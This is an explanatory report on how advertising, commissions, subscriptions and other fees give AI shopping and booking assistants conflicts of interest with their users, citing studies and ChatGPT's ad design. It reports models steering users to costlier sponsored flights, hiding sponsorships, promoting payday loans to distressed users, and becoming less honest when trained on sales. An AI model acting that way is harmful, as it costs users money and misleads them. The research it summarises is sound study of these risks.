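# How payment structures for AI intermediaries affect conflicts of interest with their users

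## What AI intermediaries are and how payment creates conflicts of interest

An AI intermediary is an AI service that advises, negotiates or buys on a person's behalf in their dealings with sellers or other parties. Examples include a chatbot that recommends hotels and a program that books the room, negotiates a broadband bill or disputes a hospital charge. The company that runs the service, called the provider here, can earn income from the user, the sellers or both, and the source of that income determines which outcomes are profitable. The provider has a conflict of interest when it earns more by doing something other than what is best for the user. Steering means directing a user towards an option because the provider earns more from it.

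*The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, attributes the demand for AI agents to the same motives that lead people to hire brokers, estate agents and headhunters: the agent's time costs less than their own, the agent is better at the task, or they would rather not reveal who is buying. They expect AI agents to be adopted first where human intermediaries already work, as in real estate, job search and some kinds of investment. Collecting quotes, negotiating terms and monitoring compliance take up a person's time, while a program can do them in parallel and continue for months. Their example is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027.

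*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes shopping agents that browse, evaluate and buy products from a user's short prompt, with little human oversight. *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026), a report by the UK's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, calls this a move from using tools to delegating outcomes. It found that most agents consumers encountered then were still narrow, and that early shopping agents took simple actions with the user's confirmation. On 30 October 2026 the CMA and three other UK regulators published a joint statement on protecting people as the use of personal agents grows.

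### Why the user cannot easily check the result

Delegating a search saves a user effort only if they don't repeat the whole search to check the result. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives a small example. A user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The price is under the user's limit, and the user can't notice the extra $25 without knowing about the cheaper offer, which never appeared on the screen.

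*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) notes that, with agents in general, the consumer may not see the options the agent passed over or how it reached its decision. Asking the agent to explain itself is a weak remedy. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) reviews experiments in which models gave plausible rationales that left out the feature that had swayed the answer.

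Economists call a service a credence good if its buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it they needed or received. Car repair is a standard example. Much of this also applies to AI intermediaries, to varying degrees. A traveller who books a hotel through one knows after a night whether the room was comfortable, but not whether a better one was available or how thoroughly the service searched. The problem is worse with insurance. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a hypothetical agent that compares policies, negotiates and buys one at a price the customer is happy with. The customer cannot tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had a reason to promote sponsored products, and may learn what the policy is worth only when making a claim.

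Checking an intermediary's work also gets harder as the user's wishes get more complicated. Shahidi and colleagues contrast a home seller, who mostly wants a high price soon, with a home buyer, who may care about commuting time, schools, safety, layout and many other things. The seller can at least compare the result with recent sales nearby, but the buyer has no single number to compare. The CMA adds that people who delegate for long enough may lose some of their ability to notice errors.

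### How payment reaches a model that has no use for money

Unlike a human broker on commission, a language model is not directly motivated by money. Shahidi and colleagues write that AI agents "do not derive utility from pecuniary compensation", and Cheong and colleagues note that they have no income to lose and no reputation to protect. By default, a general-purpose assistant that compares several brands has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) presents this as an advantage of the assistant.

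Payment influences the provider, which shapes the model. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. Control is spread over several companies. One trains the model, another may host it, and a third may add instructions and tools. A payment to any of them can change what the user gets through instructions, training, ranking or product design.

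The easiest way for a company to make an assistant favor its sponsors is to instruct it to. Most commercial assistants run on a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally never see. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a flight-booking assistant whose system prompt suggested, but did not require, giving priority to a few airlines that paid the company a commission. The assistant had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Among models of the same generation, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, so the effect of such a suggestion depends heavily on the model.

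Users can write instructions too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) ran experiments of this kind on twelve models and found that a thirty-token user prompt (a token is a word or part of one) removed the sponsorship effect on every model, except when the sponsored products were harmful. This defence takes little effort, but it depends on users already suspecting that they need it.

Training can make a model less honest without leaving a suspicious instruction for anyone to find. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for electronics. Another language model, playing the customers, picked the pitches it preferred, and the two models were trained on the winners. Nobody rewarded lying, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. After one form of this training, the Llama model won about 56% of contests against its untrained version, while the share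 of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. For the Qwen model, that share rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, although its sales hardly improved. These changes are small in absolute terms, and they come from small models and simulated buyers. But they show how a provider that earns commissions on completed sales, and trains its model on those sales, can end up with a less honest model without asking for one.

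Ranking shapes the list of options before the model or the user reads it. The best evidence comes from hotel sites, where paid ranking is an old and partly public practice. Booking.com states in *How we work* (2023) that the commission a property pays can influence its ranking. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023) uses 443,232 listings collected from a large online travel agency in the autumn of 2020. Hotels could pay a higher commission for a better position, either permanently or for a limited time. About 37% of hotels had the permanent boost, but they filled 85.5% of the places on the first page. The authority estimated that an otherwise average hotel would climb from position 397 to position 114 by buying both kinds of boost, though it worked from public data and could not rule out other explanations for part of that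 climb. An AI intermediary that read only the first page of this list would have chosen mostly among boosted hotels, even if its own provider took no commission.

Product design covers what the model can access and what the user can do with it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent that users bring with them from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The borrowed agent is convenient and well integrated, but its options may never include what other platforms sell. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", a shopping agent that buys from other retailers' sites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app, and in May 2026 it made the feature part of "Alexa for Shopping". According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the agent gives shoppers more choice, while Amazon gains from keeping them in its app and from the data on each purchase.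 Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

On all of these routes, the model may be doing exactly what its operator intended. Riedl and Desai therefore treat loyalty to the user as separate from alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* makes the same distinction.

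### The payment arrangements

Sellers pay providers in two main ways, through advertising and commissions. With advertising, a seller pays to be shown to the user or for each click, whether or not the user buys anything. OpenAI, for example, has begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT. With commissions, a seller pays for a sale or referral, usually a percentage of the price.

Users can pay an intermediary in several ways. A subscription is a fixed periodic fee, however much the service does. A usage fee is a charge for each unit of work, which in AI is often a token. A fee per result is due only when the service achieves an agreed outcome. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the example of a recruiting agent that earns one sum for each successful candidate it screens and another for each successful hire. A share-of-savings fee is a percentage of the difference between a baseline price or cost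 and what the user ends up paying.

Providers also combine these payment models. Shahidi and colleagues foresee free versions subsidised by paying customers, subscriptions with an added per-token charge, and agents bundled with a phone or a delivery service. They doubt that AI agents will earn the high percentage fees that human agents charge, because good human agents are scarce and software is easy to copy. But prices could rise with the stakes where more computing produces a better result. If extra quality stops bringing gains, they think agents may become free to users and funded by advertising, like web search.

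### An example with three hotels

Suppose a traveller asks an AI intermediary to find a room for one night, and three hotels have space. A room's value to the traveller is the most he would pay for it. His surplus is that value minus the price, before subtracting any fee to the provider.

| | Hotel A | Hotel B | Hotel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $180 | $220 | $120 |
| Worth to the traveller | $260 | $270 | $150 |
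| Traveller's surplus | $80 | $50 | $30 |
| Commission rate | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Provider earns by commission | $9 | $33 | $12 |
| Provider earns by a 25% share of savings below $240 | $15 | $5 | $30 |
| Provider earns by a flat fee | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Hotel A is best for the traveller, but a provider on commission earns the most from B. Booking B instead of A earns the provider $24 more and leaves the traveller with $30 less surplus. Unequal commission rates are only part of the cause. If all three hotels paid 10%, the provider would earn $18, $22 and $12, and would still earn the most from B because it is the most expensive. A commission of the same dollar amount on every booking would remove this difference in earnings.

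Hotel A would have to pay more than $33, over 18% of its price, to win the recommendation back, and it would want to recover some of that from guests. Teh and Wright (2022), in *Intermediation and Steering*, model a market of this kind, in which an intermediary weighs both commissions and prices when it recommends a firm. In their model, steering raises both, and prices go up as more firms enter, whereas competition usually lowers them.

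A share-of-savings fee gives the provider a reason to choose C. The fee there is $30, which takes the traveller's entire surplus, because he pays $150 in total for a room worth $150 to him. At A he would have kept $65 after the fee. Choosing C over A therefore earns the provider $15 more and leaves the traveller $65 worse off. This happens because the fee depends on the room's price but not its quality. If the three rooms were identical, the cheapest would be best for both the provider and the traveller, so this kind of fee should suit a bill for an unchanged phone line much better than a choice among different hotels.

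Raising the baseline harms the traveller in a separate way. If it rises from $240 to $300, the fees become $30, $20 and $45. The provider still earns $15 more from C than from A, so its preference has not changed, but the traveller pays $15 more whichever hotel he gets, and at C he ends up worse off than if he had stayed at home.

A flat $10 fee gives the provider no reason to prefer any of the hotels, but it also gives the provider no reason to look for A. If A is a small place that turns up only after a longer search, and that search costs an extra $3 in computing, the provider keeps $7 on A and $10 on either of the others. In the model of Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), commissions bias a broker's advice but can also improve the broker's incentive to find out what suits the customer. When customers in the model are naive about the broker's conflict, sellers raise prices and commissions,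 and nobody charges for the advice directly. Customers who think the advice is free therefore pay for it through higher prices.

The other fees create different conflicts of interest. Under a usage fee, the provider earns more from a longer search, whether or not it finds A. Under a fee of $10 per completed booking, the provider earns the same from each hotel but nothing if the traveller decides not to go, so it gains from getting him to book something.

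A fee of a quarter of the traveller's surplus would align the provider's ranking of the hotels with the traveller's. It would pay the provider $20 for A, $12.50 for B and $7.50 for C, and would also cover the cost of a $3 search. But nobody can bill for it, because only the traveller knows that Hotel A is worth $260 to him, and he has a reason to understate that figure once his bill depends on it. Actual contracts instead base payment on things both sides can measure, such as prices, savings, tokens and bookings, and conflicts of interest arise where these measures don't track the user's benefit.

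Combining payment methods does not average out their effects. If the provider collects the $10 flat fee as well as the commission, it earns $19 from hotel A, $43 from B and $22 from C. B still earns it $24 more than A, so charging the user does nothing to reduce the steering. If the provider instead combines the commission with the share of savings, it earns $24, $38 and $42. C is now the most profitable, but A, the traveller's best hotel, is still the least profitable, as it was under commission alone.

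### Three questions to put to every case

The example suggests comparing how much the provider gains from each outcome, rather than looking at the total bill. A service that earns most of its income from subscriptions may still steer users if the rest comes from sellers and varies with what users buy. The comparison should include costs as well as income, because a provider on a fixed fee gains by spending less on the work.

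The traveller sees the price of the room he gets, but he may not see the rooms he did not get, the commission rates, or where the $240 baseline came from. The intermediary's effort is even harder to observe. *Teaming Up with AI* considers a user who has an agent summarise medical records, and a provider that would rather pass the job to a cheaper language model. The user cannot directly see which model did the work. He can test the output, but accurate testing costs money. One solution is to start with a light check and inspect closely only when its result justifies the expense. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure works only for consumers who have the time and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go.

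If the provider steers the traveller to B, the traveller loses $30 of surplus and the provider keeps its $33. An AI agent has no assets to cover a loss, and Cheong and colleagues explain that under US agency law, a person who delegates generally bears the consequences of an agent's mistakes within its authority. The CMA holds that a business is responsible for how it treats consumers, whether through staff or AI. Some writers would go further and impose a duty of loyalty, a legal duty to put the client's interests ahead of one's own within the delegated task. Contracts can also shift some of the cost of a bad result. Booking.com's hotels pay their commission after the stay, which gives the company a stake in avoiding cancellations, but it still earns that commission when a guest completes his stay at B without ever hearing of A.

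## Assistants paid by sellers: ChatGPT advertising and sponsored recommendations

Every answer from a free assistant costs its provider money. When sellers cover that cost, the provider's income depends on the attention, clicks and completed sales that sellers will pay for. Much of the time this also suits the user, who may be glad to hear of a good tile shop when planning a new kitchen. The provider's and user's interests conflict when the best answer is a cheaper product, a shop that doesn't pay the provider, or advice to keep the old tiles. Charging users directly should, in principle, remove this conflict.

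The severity of the conflict depends on what a seller's payment can change. A labelled ad beneath an answer is not supposed to change the answer, while a commission gives the provider a reason to alter the recommendation. ChatGPT is the most prominent assistant that shows labelled ads. Most of the evidence on altered recommendations comes from experiments in which researchers instruct a model to favour certain sellers and count how often it does so.

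### How ads reach a ChatGPT user

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, with logged-in adults on the Free tier and on Go, a low-cost paid tier. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads carry a "sponsored" label, sit apart from the answer and do not influence it. Advertisers never see conversations, only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI shows no ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated subjects such as health and politics. Users can dismiss an ad, find out why it appeared or turn off personalisation. Free-tier users can also opt out of all ads in return for fewer free messages a day.

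In ChatGPT, one system writes the answer and another picks the ad. The ad system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has reacted to before, so a person asking about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, runs the ad auction and serves the ad. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, describe the auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. Roughly, the winner pays what it needed to beat the runner-up, and a relevant ad can beat a higher bid for an irrelevant one. Asad Awan, who leads advertising at OpenAI, told reporters that ads do not affect how the model that writes the answers operates (Quartz,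 2026).

What advertisers pay for has changed within months. OpenAI first worked directly with a small group of them, then introduced a self-service tool and the option of paying per click in May 2026. By the end of August, most campaigns paid per click or aimed at an outcome, such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). To aim ads at purchases, OpenAI needs to know which purchases happened, so advertisers install tracking code on their own sites that reports them to OpenAI.

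In the same August announcement, OpenAI put advertising revenue at an annualised $1 billion, less than 200 days after the ads launched, with tens of thousands of advertisers and ads available in over 40 countries. ChatGPT then had more than a billion weekly users, though not all of them were on tiers with ads. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives the latest figures from OpenAI's chief financial officer, an annualised $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. An annualised rate scales a short period up to a year, so a shopping peak inflates it. Even $3 billion would be under a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026, although the first figure is an annualised rate and the second is a full-year projection.

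Other companies have set similar limits on ads. According to Qiu and Mei's survey of official documents, as of May 2026, Microsoft placed ads below Copilot's answer and had an "ad voice" explain how they related to the conversation. Google showed ads above, below and, in some markets, inside its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Perplexity sold products in the chat but stated that advertisers could not pay to have theirs included. Qiu and Mei found no deployed system that openly auctioned the wording of an answer, although academics have proposed many such auctions.

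### OpenAI's case for this design

OpenAI's main argument for ads is that they widen access. Running a fast assistant for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, and without ads most of them would face tighter limits, use a weaker model or have to pay. Someone who can't afford a subscription may be better off with ads than without the assistant, even if the ads are a nuisance. OpenAI also says that people often use ChatGPT when making a decision, and that a relevant ad can then tell them about something they would want.

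The argument for separating ads from answers is that it removes the simplest way to steer users. If the model that writes the answer has no information about who has paid, it cannot mention a company because that company has paid. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep the two separate, because people who stopped trusting the answers would use ChatGPT less, and OpenAI would lose subscriptions as well as ad revenue.

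OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed the ads. But trust measures record what users believe about the answers. They would pick up clumsy advertising but could miss a slight bias towards products that sell well, because a user who doesn't notice the bias has no reason to trust the assistant less.

### What separation cannot rule out

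Separation covers what the answering model knows during a conversation, but not OpenAI's earlier decisions, such as which answers to reward in training and which version of the model to release. Suppose the company tests two versions and finds that users of one click on more ads, perhaps because its answers name more product types or end by offering to compare options. Releasing that version would raise revenue without the model being shown any advertiser's name. There is no evidence that OpenAI has chosen a model this way, but its published ad principles would not clearly forbid it. El and Zou's sales-pitch experiment shows that selecting for sales can change a model's honesty even when nobody asks for that.

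NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* also warns that users, who have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning process, cannot audit whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted the answers to favour one product over another. A label on the ad does not help, because it covers only the ad box and not the answer above it.

Qiu and Mei give a definition that shows what an audit would need. The commercial influence of an arrangement on a product is

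P(product | arrangement, user, context) − P(product | no arrangement, user, context),

where P is the probability that the assistant recommends the product or the user selects it. Anyone can estimate the first term by asking ChatGPT the same question many times. The second requires a version of ChatGPT that advertising has never influenced. An outsider could compare accounts that carry ads with accounts that don't, and this would catch a tilt confined to the former. It would miss a tilt in a model that serves both.

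Qiu and Mei also sort influence by how hard it is to see. Naming a product is the most visible kind. Less visible kinds are framing a whole category, redirecting what the user does next, and gradually shaping what the user wants. A separate, labelled ad unit works well for product mentions, but less well against an answer that presents buying something as the natural response to a problem, because such an answer may not contain an ad.

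The boundary between ads and answers in ChatGPT may also shift. In August, OpenAI said it would explore letting businesses interact with users "in more native ways" within ChatGPT. It repeated that ads would remain separate from answers, but the separation becomes harder to see if users can chat with a business inside the assistant. Ads can also enter through outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines ad-serving tools that connect to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. An assistant's maker could keep its own ads out of the answers and still pass on a paid result from one of these tools.

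A model can favour a company without any payment from a seller. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* found in a test that Anthropic's Claude, given a free choice, wrote code using Anthropic's own software kit more than 80% of the time, and that OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's kit essentially every time. Claude mostly kept to its choice even when told that the rival was better. Training data could explain this as easily as intent, and a rule about advertisers would not prevent it in either case.

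### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Wu and colleagues tested the opposite design, in which the model that writes the answer is told who pays. In their flight-booking experiment, most models favoured the more expensive sponsored flight. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and drew the sponsoring airlines at random each time, so a preference for a particular airline could not explain the result.

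Models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed disadvantaged. Letting the models reason before answering widened this gap. It raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for privileged users and lowered it by about 9 points for disadvantaged users, though the decrease was within the margin of error.

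To separate the motives, Wu and colleagues gave the models a commission rate and the user's wealth, and fitted this equation to their choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β · (c₁ − c₂)/w + γ · r · c₂)

Here c₁ is the price of the ordinary flight, c₂ the price of the sponsored one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. α measures a model's general tendency to favour sponsors, β the weight it gives to the user's money and γ the weight it gives to the company's commission. Most models favoured sponsors and also responded to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was inconsistent. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated this test on GPT-3.5 with the same outcome. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by no more than seven points, whereas raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000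 changed it by about 80. The model was following the suggestion to favour certain airlines, with little regard to how much the company would earn.

When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average, and weaker models did so most often.

In another test, the user asked to book with a specific non-sponsored airline. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The models misled users by omission and tone, though Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any reply. When the models introduced the sponsored flight, on average they omitted the sponsorship 65% of the time and the price 21% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably in about 95% of cases. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did so, but it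 failed to mention the sponsorship 98% of the time.

These figures on tone and omission are less reliable than they look, because another language model graded the replies. *Just Ask for a Table* had three models grade the same thousand replies. One found concealed sponsorship in 5% of them and another in 34%. Even the main measure, the share of sponsored recommendations, ranged from 47% to 71% depending on the grader. The finding that models often comply holds whichever grader is used, but small differences between models may not.

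Instructions from the company can also protect users, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini instead recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A provider that wants an honest assistant therefore has to test how its instructions change the assistant's recommendations.

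The worst results involved payday loans, short-term loans at very high cost. When lenders were the sponsors and the user made a relevant request, GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71% of the time. In the replication, users described financial distress. Ten open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did so in all 200 of theirs. The replication counted any reply that named a lender as promotion, even if the reply warned against it. Its check of 30 replies suggested such cases were rare, but a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of several per cent. Even so, these models rarely refused, although they had safety training that might have led them to do so.

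### How far sponsored messages move buyers

A recommendation does no harm if the user ignores it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how people respond to recommendations. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

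| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

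The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

The difference between the search page and the chatbot that only showed sponsored books first was not statistically significant. This is some of the best experimental support for OpenAI's design, since it suggests that paid placement has a modest effect if the wording stays neutral. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, the rate at which people chose them more than doubled, and labels and a warning did little to reduce it. Disclosure may work well enough for ads that are separate from the answer but fail when the assistant itself recommends the sponsored product.

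Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in exchange for their book, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the rest. The share keeping their book fell by around five percentage points after participants learned about the sponsorship. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can redirect choices, but not that the buyers lost much. This is partly because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were as good as the others on average, whereas a provider on commission gains most from promoting goods that are expensive or that nobody would choose unprompted.

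Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, looked at commissions in travel. One language model, playing a booking site, had instructions to maximise commission and wrote messages recommending trips. A second model, playing the traveller, read each message and rated how well the trip seemed to fit, how trustworthy and risky it seemed, and how urgent the decision felt. A fixed formula then determined whether the traveller accepted:

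(value − price) + effect of the message ≥ threshold × budget

The message could change a trip's apparent value by at most 5% of the traveller's budget. For instance, a message that raised the perceived fit by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 added $6 of apparent value for a traveller with a $1,000 budget. For comparison, the same model rated each trip after reading only a statement of the price, the commission rate and any extras.

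Across 143 such pairs, the sales message produced a net eleven extra acceptances (7.69 percentage points) when a Qwen model played the traveller. With a Llama model it produced a net five (3.50 points), which was not statistically significant, although a larger sample of 270 showed a significant increase of 2.96 points. These effects are much smaller than those on the book buyers, even though Liu selected trips close to the point of acceptance, where a small push can change the decision. The formula limits how much a message can do, and more than half of the sales messages were hedged or amounted to refusals. Liu presents TourMart as a way for a booking site or regulator to audit an assistant. Its percentages do not estimate how often real travellers book the wrong trip, and they exclude any steering in which trip the assistant recommends.

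### What a user can do about it

*Just Ask for a Table* tested four additions to the user's message, each at most thirty tokens long. Without them, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. Asking the assistant to drop its role and act as an independent adviser reduced that rate only to 20.1%. Telling it to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors reduced the rate to 3.7%, and telling it to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule reduced it to 2.4%. The most effective addition asked for a neutral comparison table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. It cut the rate to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. The most resistant model, IBM's granite-4.0-micro, still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time.

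*Just Ask for a Table* found that an instruction from the booking site to serve only the customer cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table cut it to zero.

The request works so well partly because it specifies what the model should optimise. The two flights were designed to have comparable schedules, so the cheaper one was the better choice. In the three-hotel example, the same request could lead the traveller to Hotel C, which has the lowest price but gives him the least surplus. A user who cares about more than price would have to state those other preferences, and would still see only the options the model had received.

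The replication tested its four additions only on flights, not on loans, so there is no measurement of whether they would stop a model from promoting a payday lender. The paper argues that the additions would be of little use there, because a person in financial distress cannot shop around, and that safety training is the only control left. It also predicts that comparison sites will limit how much sponsors can overcharge. That is plausible for airfares, but the Danish hotel data showed that a comparison site can sell positions in its own list.

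### Instructed models and deployed products

The travel blog View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objects that the flight study did not catch anyone steering users, because the models were following the researchers' instructions to favour sponsors. It adds that the study treats the lowest price as the best result for the user, while a wealthier traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline.

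The point about price is much weaker because the sponsors were random, so the better airline was as likely to be the cheaper one as the more expensive one. The point about instructions is correct and limits what the results mean. The 83% rate for Grok 4.1 Fast measures how readily the model would comply if a company took commissions and added a sentence to the system prompt. This matters because a human travel agent given the same order might object or resign. The rate does not show that any flight recommendations from Grok as xAI deploys it are sponsored. Salvi and colleagues also told their chatbots to persuade, so their result has the same limit.

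Without such an instruction, the effect can reverse. In an experiment reported by Columbia Business School, a "Sponsored" tag made shopping agents less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform made them more likely to. The agents were choosing for a shopper, and no operator had asked them to favour sponsored goods. Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026) examines this difference by varying which party the shopping agent is assigned to, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). Its subtitle uses the term "role-induced sponsorship bias", which attributes the bias to the role assigned to the model.

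There is little evidence on answers outside such set-ups. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum searched 279 first replies by GPT models to people asking what to buy, written between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 63 contained recommending language and none contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In GPT-5.4 answers from 2026, such phrases appeared for 9.5% of prompts that mentioned buying or booking and for none that asked for a recommendation. The study, by a company that monitors how brands appear in AI answers, counts phrases and does not test for sponsorship. Its older replies give a rough picture of the assistant before ads, when it informed people and seldom pushed them towards a purchase. A change in that pattern would be worth investigating, but it would not prove that advertising was the cause.

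The experiments show why the separation matters for ChatGPT, but they cannot show whether it holds in practice. If OpenAI removed it, the models' reluctance to act against users' interests would protect users unevenly.

### Equal commissions as a partial remedy

A provider could also take money from sellers on terms that give it less reason to favor one over another. In a March 2025 interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that OpenAI would not accept payment to change a product's placement but might charge an affiliate fee of around 2% when a user bought something found through ChatGPT. Instant Checkout, which OpenAI announced in September 2025, was similar. It let people buy inside the chat, and under its launch terms merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee would not influence product results.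 Qiu and Mei count Instant Checkout as part of OpenAI's commerce infrastructure, alongside the ads.

A single rate for all sellers solves one problem by ending the bidding that raises commissions and prices in Teh and Wright's model, since no seller can offer a higher rate than another.

As the hotel example showed, an equal percentage still favours the more expensive product, but a low rate shrinks the difference. At 2%, the provider would gain 80 cents by choosing Hotel B over Hotel A, instead of $24. The difference is larger for flights, because the sponsored tickets in the flight experiment cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $700. At the same rate, a typical sponsored ticket would earn the provider $27 and a typical alternative $12. A fixed fee per booking would close the gap for hotels, but it would be hard to apply across a whole shop, because a fee that is trivial on a laptop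 could exceed the profit on a phone cable.

A low commission rate keeps the conflict of interest small but raises little money. At a 2% commission, OpenAI would need to handle $150 billion of purchases a year to match $3 billion in annual advertising revenue. A provider in need of revenue would be tempted to raise the rate or to run ads as well. Raising the rate proportionally increases every difference in what the provider earns from one recommendation over another. Ads bring back differences in what sellers pay, since advertisers bid different amounts.

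The rate is also equal only among sellers who pay it. If Hotel A has not signed up, the provider earns nothing from A and $4.40 from B, so A has to join to remove this disadvantage. The provider may also have other income from a product, for example because it makes the product. Wu and colleagues account for this by defining the company's gain from a sale as a base profit plus the commission, and an equal rate does not change the base profit.

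Equal commission rates would work by changing the company's incentives and would do little to the model directly. In the flight experiments, once the system prompt had told the models whom to favour, they hardly distinguished between a 1% and a 20% commission. If the prompt still named preferred partners, the models would probably keep recommending them whatever the commission. Equal rates would help only if the company, with less to gain from favouring a particular seller, stopped writing such prompts and stopped selecting models based on the sales they produce.

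Even when commission rates are equal, the provider earns nothing if the user buys nothing. Someone who asks whether a four-year-old laptop needs replacing might do best to spend $60 on a new battery. At a 2% commission, the provider would earn $1.20 if the user bought the battery and $20 if the user bought a new $1,000 laptop. If the old laptop only needs a few unused programs removed, the provider would earn nothing by giving the right answer.

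## Assistants paid by subscription

A provider that charges $20 a month for an assistant and takes no money from sellers earns the same whether the assistant tells a user to buy a new laptop, replace the battery or delete a few unused programs. This removes the conflict of interest behind most of the steering described so far. The provider still wants the user to renew, and he will do so if he thinks the service is worth the money. The provider's interest therefore matches his only to the extent that he can judge what he is getting.

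### The case for charging users

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, argued for this kind of payment when the best-known assistants were Siri and Alexa. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise and disclose conflicts of interest and put the user's interests first. They think a provider whose revenue depends on how the assistant operates will probably have to choose between revenue and loyalty, but that it avoids this choice if it earns money because people use the assistant, regardless of what the assistant does for them. Subscriptions work this way, and so does including the assistant in the price of a phone.

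They consider disclosure a poor substitute. Companies that must declare a conflict tend to bury the declaration in their terms of use or, where the law forbids that, show so many notices that people dismiss them. The book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues is consistent with this view, since labels and a warning did little to make a chatbot less persuasive.

Charging users may also improve the service. Aguirre and colleagues expect people to tell a trusted assistant more, which lets it do better work. If hotels pay the company behind the assistant, the traveller in the three-hotel example has good reason to hide the most he would pay for a room, because a hotel could use that figure to raise his price. If he pays a fixed fee and no seller is involved, he can state the figure freely and get a search that fits him.

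Both of the business models that Aguirre and colleagues describe can still create conflicts of interest. A phone maker that bundles an assistant may also sell music, storage and accessories, and it then loses money when the assistant sends people to a rival. Aguirre and colleagues mention that assistants can deliberately increase people's reliance on connected products. Their subscription model has a cheap basic version with extra capabilities for sale, which gives the provider a reason to leave the basic version unsatisfying.

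### Anthropic's ad-free pledge

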